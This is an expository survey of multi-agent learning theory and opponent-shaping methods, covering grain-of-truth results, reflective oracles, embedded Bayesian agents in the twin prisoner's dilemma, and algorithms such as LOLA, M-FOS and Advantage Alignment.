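*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only a fixed list of policies. Each policy cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. One policy never defects first. A player with this list does best to cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon, then defect for good. That behaviour is also on the list, so the two players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate for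 ever or both end up defecting for ever.

Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks the condition, because the best response to the expanded list is not on it. For instance, a player that might be facing tit-for-tat could have reason to defect for a while and then try to restore cooperation. Adding the missing best response changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing. A solution needs a list that already contains the best responses to itself, a circularity that Meulemans and colleagues describe as the core of the problem.

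### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that such lists are hard to find. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), illustrate his argument with two short-sighted players of a game like matching pennies. Each believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. If the matcher estimates that heads comes up 53% of the time, its best response is to play heads for certain. The mismatcher's estimate also leads it to choose one side for certain. Each player therefore plays heads for sure in some rounds and tails for sure in others. No biased coin describes this behaviour, so no amount of data will correct the mistake.

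Nachbar's argument applies to Bayesian players, even those who plan ahead. It doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it makes the theorem's condition look very demanding. A grain of truth is still possible, as the prisoner's dilemma list shows. Players who expected the right equilibrium from the start would also satisfy the condition, though they would have nothing left to learn.

Foster and Young's own theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players can start with any beliefs, be as patient as they like, and use any learning rule based on observed actions, Bayesian or not, but they always maximise their expected payoff exactly. If the random changes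 are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players are short-sighted, the mismatcher has alternated for ten rounds, and the matcher expects tails next. The matcher will play tails for certain. If the mismatcher also predicts well, it expects this and plays heads, so the matcher's forecast is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

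But a player that maximises exactly will randomise only if its two actions are worth exactly the same. Suppose the matcher earns 1.01 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. It is indifferent only if it expects heads with probability 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. If it expects heads any more often, it always plays heads. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, so a learning rule can have produced only finitely many forecasts. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that one of those forecasts makes the player exactly indifferent is zero. The proof for patient players is longer, because they might use predictable threats and promises, but it also relies on such a coincidence being unlikely.

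The predictions aren't necessarily bad all the time. In an authors' manuscript of the paper, bad predictions occur "in almost every time period", while in the published abstract they occur "a positive fraction of the time". The weaker wording fits the theorem better, because the theorem's test is whether the average squared error goes to zero.

The theorem has several exceptions. An outside observer may still see regularities. For example, if both players of matching pennies use fictitious play, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach equilibrium even though neither player can predict the next move. Players that know each other's payoffs could work out the equilibrium directly. The proof also requires exact maximisation, whereas a Boltzmann-rational player randomises even when one action is better than another. This seems the most important exception for reinforcement learning,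 where policies are usually a little random.

The theorem also doesn't show that prediction fails in games such as the foraging game, where each forager can settle on a side, but Foster and Young extend a weaker version of it to every finite game. If the random changes to the payoffs follow a normal distribution, they are occasionally large enough to turn any game into something like matching pennies, so there is always some chance that prediction fails.

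### Reflective oracles

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A perfect predictor of programs would also lead to a contradiction, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid both problems with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

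Any program can ask the oracle whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than p. The given program may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if the two are equal. A program might ask whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle then answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which makes either answer acceptable. Players in matching pennies also randomise, because a definite prediction of either player's move would lead that player to change it.

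Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a list of policies that contains its own best responses. They began with every program that can consult the oracle, which includes every ordinary computable policy. A Bayesian average over all these programs can also be computed by a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list too. They still had to show that the best response to this average is on the list.

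Suppose going left has an average value of 0.9 and going right has an average value of 0.6. A program can output 1 with probability (0.9 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and goes left if so. If the two values were reversed, the probability would be 0.35 and the agent would go right. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly 0.5 and the oracle could answer at random, but either choice would be optimal. The agent's whole procedure is therefore a program that consults the oracle, so it is already on the list. Any number of such agents can meet, and each will have given the others positive probability from the start.

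This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their theorem covers almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas the games here have payoffs that a program can compute. Those numbers are so few that a random draw has probability zero of landing on one.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win all of them by playing tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because, under its prior, any departure from always playing heads will probably bring zero reward forever. Avoiding that risk is rational, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct this belief.

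Thompson sampling, a form of the posterior sampling described earlier, solves this problem. The agent acts for a while on one hypothesis drawn from its beliefs and then draws another, which gives it experience varied enough to learn from. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable multi-agent environment. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never arise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that the Thompson-sampling agents are also on one another's lists of hypotheses, so the grain of truth extends to unknown games.

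### Agents that predict themselves

All of these agents leave themselves out of their picture of the world. Meulemans and colleagues call them "decoupled" and propose an alternative, the embedded Bayesian agent. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", meaning the agent itself, the other agents and everything else, and gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore learns from what it does as well as from what it sees. If λ is a universe, h the history and w the agent's current probability for each universe, then after taking action a the agent updates to

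w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / Σ w(λ′ | h) λ′(a | h), where the sum runs over all universes λ′.

To choose an action, the agent supposes it has already taken each one, updates its beliefs accordingly, and calculates the reward it should then expect. A decoupled agent doesn't make this update, because it treats its own choice as carrying no information about the world.

An agent can also use self-prediction to plan. It plans one step ahead and assumes that afterwards it will act as its model of itself predicts. Because its past actions came from the same kind of planning, the self-model gradually learns to predict good future choices, and planning one step on top of those predictions lets the agent, in effect, look further ahead. Under an extra condition, this approaches unlimited planning. No one has proved that the condition holds for any broad set of hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues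 show that it fails for one of the most natural sets. They therefore also analyse agents that plan more steps ahead as time goes on.

An agent can reasonably learn about the world from its own actions if other agents work in similar ways. Two programs may be copies of the same model, or may have found the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity and measure it by comparing the joint probability of the agent's policy and the rest of the world with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the agent's policy and another's are each equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". If they are independent, both cooperate with probability 1/4, which equals the product of the separate probabilities, so the similarity is log₂(1) = 0. If they always agree, both cooperate with probability 1/2, which is twice that product, so the similarity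 is log₂(2) = 1 bit.

Self Other-Modeling, described in the previous section, also relies on similarity between agents, but its designers build the similarity in, whereas an embedded agent can learn how similar the others are to itself. This helps it predict what another agent will do in a situation new to both, because it can consider what it would probably do itself. A predictor that takes similarity into account does at least as well as one that ignores it, on average across the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its prior. It may learn more slowly in a world whose agents are less alike than the prior suggests.

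### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Similarity changes behaviour most clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. In the version used by Meulemans and colleagues, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. A decoupled agent defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent reasons that the copy will make the same choice as it does, so it cooperates to earn 2 rather than 1.

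The agent can cooperate without being certain that the other player is a copy. Suppose it thinks the other player is a copy with probability α, and otherwise an unrelated agent that cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 2α + 2q(1 − α) on average, and defecting earns α + (1 + 2q)(1 − α). The difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if α is above one half, whatever the value of q.

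Two such agents can also learn that they are alike. Suppose they play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Both start with α = 0.2 and defect. Identical agents always make the same choice here, so each matching choice makes it more likely that they are copies. If m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, the probability that the other agent is a copy is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8m). The values of m below are illustrative.

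| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate. If constant defection were a more common policy, so that m never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on their priors. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, because a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The argument is reasonable for actual copies, but it's much less clear how far it extends to agents that merely resemble each other.

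### What the agents converge to

Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define a new solution, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs must correctly predict what actually happens. An agent may believe that its actions are linked to those of others. Two cooperating agents that each believe "the other cooperates if and only if I do" meet both conditions, though neither ever defects and so never finds out whether the belief is true.

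They prove that embedded agents in a repeated game get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, given a grain of truth and a prior that gives every finite history positive probability. To supply the grain of truth, they use reflective oracles or a related device of their own, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers questions about a single shared prediction model, which brings it closer to the learned predictors of machine learning, but it requires every agent to use the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

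The new equilibrium rules out very little once agents also have to learn about rewards, or see only part of what happens. In that setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent could keep following a terrible policy, like the mismatcher that never tried tails, because it believes that anything else would be catastrophic. The same is true of the corresponding equilibrium for decoupled agents, so in this setting a decoupled agent can even cooperate with its twin if it wrongly believes that its own action causes the twin's. The theorem therefore establishes that the agents' expectations will match what they observe, but we can conclude almost nothing from it about whether they will behave well, which depends on their priors and on how much they explore.

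No computer can run the agents built on reflective oracles or the reflective universal inductor. However, Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that an algorithm can keep revising its answer to each question until it settles on the right one, though no one can tell in general when it has settled. Their algorithm takes the first k questions, rounds the answers to a grid that gets finer as k grows, and runs each program for k steps to check that no answer contradicts what the program does. It then adds another question, going back to change earlier answers if it gets stuck. Approximation is therefore possible in principle, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

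Level-k reasoning and interactive POMDPs with a fixed maximum level can run on real computers, at least for small problems, but they lack the guarantee because their models exclude agents as sophisticated as themselves. Kalai and Lehrer's players are also computable if their lists are short and simple enough. Meulemans and colleagues see large neural networks that predict actions and observations together as a closer practical counterpart to the ideal agent. Such networks predict the same kinds of things as the ideal agent, but the proofs don't apply to them. A later section describes an algorithm inspired by the group's theory.

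### Does a twin's choice give a reason to cooperate?

An embedded agent cooperates with its twin because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin is cooperating too. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects, and the agent's action has no effect on the choice of the twin, which decides independently in another room. A causal decision theorist can agree that the two will almost certainly act alike and still object that the agent would have earned 1 more by defecting, whatever the twin does.

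Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential approach. It allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning excludes, and it fits current machine learning models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and don't easily represent the effect of an intervention. They also cite philosophers who defend evidential reasoning, including Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to make inconsistent choices over time. More generally, they argue that an agent that is part of the world it predicts shouldn't treat its own choices as if they came from outside that world.

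The first two reasons show that the approach is useful and convenient, but not that an agent which defects against its twin is making a mistake. The argument from simplicity doesn't show this either, since it supports the belief that the twins will act alike, which both sides can accept. They disagree about whether a correlation that the agent can't influence should count when it chooses, and better predictions won't resolve that disagreement.

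A designer may care more about what happens if the agent is wrong about the similarity. In the repeated example, suppose the other player is a stranger that always defects. After three rounds the agent cooperates, earns 0 instead of 1, and sees that the two choices differ. An exact copy could not have chosen differently, so the agent drops the hypothesis that the stranger is one and goes back to defecting. The mistake affects only one round. If the game had a single round with high stakes, the agent would have no chance to recover.

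## Can an agent anticipate and influence how another agent learns?

The agents in the previous section mostly tried to predict one another's actions. A learning-aware agent also predicts how another agent's policy will change with experience, and acts partly to influence that change. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a partner.

### Why independent learners defect

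Most work on opponent shaping starts with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated form of the game in the first section. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs that can be read as years in prison. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

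In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual tit-for-tat and constant mutual defection are both equilibria. Naive learners, which each improve their own policy as though the other player's were fixed, nearly always end up in mutual defection. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners received an average payoff of −1.98 per round.

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p if I cooperated in the last round and q if I defected. Cooperating lowers my payoff by 1 now and raises my expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q), so I gain only if p − q is above one half (ignoring discounting). If p and q are random values between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. Early in training, then, defecting gives a higher payoff against most partners, and as each player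 learns to defect, the other loses any reason to cooperate.

A naive learner also has no reason to adopt tit-for-tat. The best response to a fixed partner of this kind is either to always cooperate or to always defect. Reciprocating is useful because of what it teaches the partner, which a naive learner doesn't take into account.

### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues put it back in with a method called LOLA, short for the title of their paper. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be their expected returns. Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the derivatives with respect to θ¹ and θ². A naive learner in the position of agent 1 takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own return:

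θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹.

A LOLA agent assumes that agent 2 is about to take a step of this kind, of size η, and evaluates its own return after that step:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + η∇₂V²).

If the step is small, this is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + η(∇₂V²)ᵀ∇₂V¹.

Agent 1 then differentiates with respect to θ¹. LOLA keeps the part that comes from agent 1's influence on agent 2's step, and ignores the fact that ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹. The update is

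θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

In the extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product gives the direction in which agent 1 can change its policy so that agent 2's next learning step benefits agent 1.

A simple example shows the term's effect. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round. Over a long game, their average payoffs are V¹ = −2 + 2c − rc and V² = −2 + 2rc − c. If r and c are both 0.5, the derivative of V¹ with respect to r is −0.5, so a naive agent 1 learns to reciprocate less. The extra term is η × (2 − r) × 2 = 3η. With η = 0.5, this is 1.5, which is larger than the 0.5 it has to offset, so a LOLA agent learns to reciprocate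 more. Once r is above 0.5, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and starts learning to do so.

With exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the score for full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for naive learners. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents learned to choose heads and tails with equal probability, while naive learners kept changing their strategies in response to each other.

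Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters by fitting a network to the other agent's observed actions, which is agent modelling in the ordinary sense.

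A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, so either member of a naive pair would gain by switching to LOLA. An agent that anticipated a LOLA step instead of a naive one did no better against LOLA than another LOLA agent did. This was an encouraging sign that learners would not enter an arms race, but Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based rules and left other ways of exploiting LOLA to future work.

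### Objections to LOLA

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. This error can lead to very low payoffs. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) set the payoff for a crash at −100, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each drove straight ahead in order to teach the other to swerve.

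LOLA needs the other agent's payoffs and its parameters, or an estimate of those parameters good enough to differentiate through. The second derivatives it uses take a lot of computation and are very noisy when estimated from samples. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2017 announcement that LOLA needed a lot of memory and computing power, and could be unstable when it had to estimate the other agent's policy. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, although a patient agent might accept a loss over many steps to get the other agent to behave more favorably toward it.

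Several successors fixed individual faults. *COLA*, for instance, learns a pair of update rules that are consistent with each other, so neither agent has to wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner, but the method still looks only one step ahead.

### M-FOS and extortion

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats shaping as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the underlying game. The state is the pair of policies the agents have just used, the action is the policy M-FOS will use in the next episode, and the reward is its return from that episode. The other agent learns between episodes, but M-FOS never differentiates through that learning and doesn't require knowledge of the learning rule. It learns by trial and error which sequences of policies yield high returns, in these experiments over 100 of the other agent's updates.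 Its input included the other agent's policy in the matrix games, but only past play in the Coin Game.

| Opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees a score of at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The naive learner's update steps were too small for it to adapt to these switches.

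Whether M-FOS beat LOLA depended on the optimiser used to train it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and a standard policy-gradient method, and reported the better result for each pairing. The genetic algorithm found the policy that beats LOLA. With the policy-gradient method, the two agents practically tied, at −1.03 and −1.02.

M-FOS can exploit more than slow learning. Lu and colleagues matched it with an agent that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and computed a near-perfect response, and M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The earlier example with r and c includes some of these strategies. If r = 0.8, agent 1's gain over mutual defection is always twice agent 2's, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it −1.4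 while agent 1 earns −0.8. At r = 0.6 the ratio is seven to one, but agent 2 gains so little from cooperating that a gradual learner will take longer to learn to do it. At r = 1 the strategy is tit-for-tat and the gains are equal.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated only after each had first trained against naive learners and then played the other more and more often. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation and that training two shapers together produces reciprocity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS led weaker learners to full and fair cooperation when its objective was the average reward of both players, though this objective drops the assumption that the agent is selfish.

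### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, keep LOLA's idea but remove the second derivatives. They assume agent 2 tries to maximise its own return and is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses better actions more often. Agent 1 can then influence agent 2 by changing the return agent 2 gets from its actions.

The method relies on advantages. Agent i's advantage at step t, Aⁱₜ, is how much better the actions just taken are for agent i than its average prospects in that state. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

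A¹ₜ + βγ(Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ, where the sum runs over all earlier steps k,

β is the other agent's reliability and γ the discount factor. The sum in brackets records whether the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far. If it has, agent 1 favours actions that are good for agent 2, and if it hasn't, agent 1 favours actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, and βγ = 0.75. If the sum over the past is +1, the total is −1 + 0.75 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If the sum is −1, the total is −2.5, so agent 1 becomes much less likely to cooperate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that, for policies parameterised in a certain way, LOLA's extra term is also a product of the two agents' advantages.

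Agent 1 no longer needs agent 2's parameters, but it has to estimate A²ₜ. The published algorithm does this from agent 2's actual rewards, which rivals outside a laboratory rarely disclose. In a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both sides' valuations public because their agent would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why selfish shapers exploit some partners and cooperate with others. A learning-aware agent gains by extorting naive learners, which leads it away from constant defection because an extortioner has to reward cooperation at least some of the time. When two extortioners meet, each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each learns to cooperate more. In terms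 of the earlier example, two agents with r = 0.8 both gain by raising r towards 1.

In tests using exact derivatives in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones even when they began by always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they trained against each other. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection, but including naive agents in the group reliably led the learning-aware ones to cooperate.

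The explanation also accounts for why LOLA agents cooperate less when they look further ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's real parameters. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the partner, which is itself an extortioner, and the two agents cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA simulate many steps, the simulated learner drifted away from the real partner, the agents tried to extort each other, and both did badly. As expected, a new naive learner trained against one of these policies gave in to extortion.

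### Cooperation without naive learners

All of these methods build in special treatment of the other agent's learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this is unnecessary. Their agents are small recurrent networks that take in the whole history of a game. Each game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each payoff is 2 higher than in Foerster and colleagues' version, so mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

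Each learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy that remembers only the previous round and whose five probabilities are drawn at random. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has, so it has to infer this from the partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that treats the other agent as part of the environment and never explicitly predicts it. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents in the previous section. A PPI agent trains one network to predict everything in its own history: observations, rewards and its own actions. To choose an action a after history h, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, estimates the action's value Q(h, a), and picks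 a with probability proportional to

p(a | h) exp(βQ(h, a)),

where p(a | h) is the network's prediction of what the agent itself would do and β sets how strongly the values count. It then retrains the network on the games it has played, so that the improved behaviour becomes the new prediction, and repeats the process 30 times.

Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 random seeds. Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training setup at a time. Agents that trained only against another learner, without the fixed policies, ended in mutual defection. So did agents that kept the diverse pool of opponents but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. They received the five probabilities of a fixed policy or a label for a learner.

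The proposed explanation adapts the one from 2024. An agent that faces many unknown partners learns to identify each one and switch to a best response within the game, without changing its network's weights. Within a single game it therefore behaves like a naive learner, and agents whose weights change slowly from game to game can extort it. Since every learning agent is both target and extortioner, mutual extortion should lead to cooperation, as before. An agent that knows from the start whom it faces doesn't need to adapt during the game, so it can't be extorted in this way.

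Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed policies, then had it play against specific ones. It found the best response to each within a single game.

Weis and colleagues then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C version earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular, and they suspect it had found a complicated trick that worked on one particular frozen network.

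In the experiment for the last step of the argument, two agents that had learned extortion were trained against each other. The PPI agents moved towards cooperation, both within each game and from one game to the next. The A2C agents did so at first, but on some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

This is good evidence that each link can hold, and it is stronger for PPI than for A2C. It's less clear that the full experiment works through extortion. Agents in a mixed pool might learn to test whether a partner reciprocates and to cooperate if it does, since that earns more reward against the minority of fixed policies that resemble tit-for-tat. Two such agents could cooperate without either extorting the other. Labelling the partners would destroy this kind of cooperation too, because each agent could then learn a separate policy for learners. Weis and colleagues did find evidence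 for extortion in games from partway through training, where both agents tried to extort each other in the early rounds and cooperation then rose. A more decisive test would make extortion impossible but still require agents to identify their partners.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy setting for these methods because it has only two actions and both players see everything, so they always know who defected. In larger games, cooperation may take a long series of moves, and an agent has to infer from those moves whether its partner is cooperating at all.

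*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison, a set of tournaments covering four matrix games and the Coin Game. The paper's own entrant, DUOS, uses a learning rule learned by a second network instead of one designed by a person. This second network is trained to maximise the agent's reward over a whole lifetime of matches, and during play it uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience.

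By the end of 50 matches of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had led a naive learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds, while DUOS itself cooperated in 16%. To test whether DUOS's final policy alone could explain this, Lee and colleagues used that policy from the first match onwards. The naive learner then cooperated only 14% of the time, so DUOS must have brought about the cooperation by changing its policy over the matches. Two copies of DUOS also cooperated with each other almost completely by the end. However, when copies met during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both copies' rewards, which weakens this as evidence about selfish agents.

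In the Coin Game, DUOS no longer shaped its opponents. The rule it learned was practically the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, and it came third of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the rule's form, which in this game could only rescale an ordinary learning step. M-FOS and SHAPER, a simplified version of M-FOS from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), both finished ahead of DUOS. However, both had trained only against naive learners, and in Chicken they did not swerve and had the lowest scores of all when they played copies of themselves.

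Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce each rival method before including it. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than its inventors had reported. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce Advantage Alignment or LOQA, the method it builds on, so they left both out. A failed reproduction can result from a small implementation detail, but this one makes Advantage Alignment's score in Commons Harvest, the most impressive large-scale result in this area, harder to rely on. In that game, seven agents see only part of an orchard, as raw pixels, and the apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 on a scale where a well-trained selfish agent scores about 1, and the best alternative scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues had selected the best of 10 training runs, following the rules of an earlier contest, so the score is weak evidence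 of how a typical run would turn out.

Meulemans and colleagues tested their 2024 algorithm in CleanUp-lite, a game where two agents pick apples that grow faster if one of them spends time cleaning a river. Either agent can also briefly freeze the other with a "zap". Their agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by rival methods, so an agent can earn more by being exploited than by being in constant conflict. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly. The naive agents would have learned too slowly from scratch, so the researchers had to handle them differently than in the prisoner's dilemma.

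Hidden information also seems to make it harder to shape how other agents learn. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to shape other agents' beliefs instead of their policy parameters. It improved behaviour in simple, controlled games, but in richer games where players have secret roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated values and on the scale of the gradients. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models, though so far only in small matrix games.

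An agent can also influence what another learns without modelling its learning. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) train a model that predicts how the other player will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent estimates the other player's interests by applying its own value function with the two roles swapped, much as Self Other-Modeling does with policies. It uses this estimate to learn one policy that helps the other player and one that harms it, and switches between them according to how cooperative the other player seems. Standard learners that would otherwise have defected learned to cooperate with this agent in matrix games and CleanUp-lite.

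Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players because an agent with only one opponent knows who defected and can punish that player alone. The Advantage Alignment formula extends to larger groups by summing the advantages of all the other agents, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it in that form. But in a larger group, retaliation can also hurt agents that cooperated. For example, an agent that retaliates by overpicking in a shared orchard also takes apples from everyone who held back.

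## When does an explicit model of others improve results?

Even a perfect forecast of another agent may not help. Höpner (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, tested this in Cooperative Navigation, a grid game where two agents have to cover tiles. A learner given its partner's true action probabilities at every step learned no noticeably faster than one without a model. A learner could do well by heading for the nearest tile and switching to another if its partner got there first, so it had little use for a forecast.

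A model of other agents can improve results only if its predictions would change what the agent does. It is hard to show that the model caused an improvement, because an agent with a model usually also has more memory, more training data or a larger network than the baseline agent.

### Foraging in fog

Petran and Edelkamp designed their foraging experiments to test when a model of other agents helps. One of their two 11-by-11 maps has five pieces of food close together in the middle, and the other has seven pieces spread out behind walls. The maps are symmetric, so two equally good foragers should collect 2.5 pieces each on the dense map and 3.5 each on the sparse one. A forager can see up to two cells away in thick fog and five in thin fog, but never through walls.

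Petran and Edelkamp use a transformer to produce their heatmap of the rival's likely destination from up to 50 of the learner's past observations. To train it, they label every step of each finished game with the food that the rival reached next. The baseline is the same value network without the heatmap.

Both learners trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food but gives up on a piece if it estimates that the learner is closer. Each configuration had three training runs with different random seeds. Some learners updated their value estimates from one reward at a time and others from three. Using three rewards made training much more reliable. The table shows how much more food the modelling agent collected than the baseline on the sparse map, with three-reward updates. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training.

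| Rival | Fog | Advantage with the heatmap | Advantage with a blank heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (the training opponent) | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
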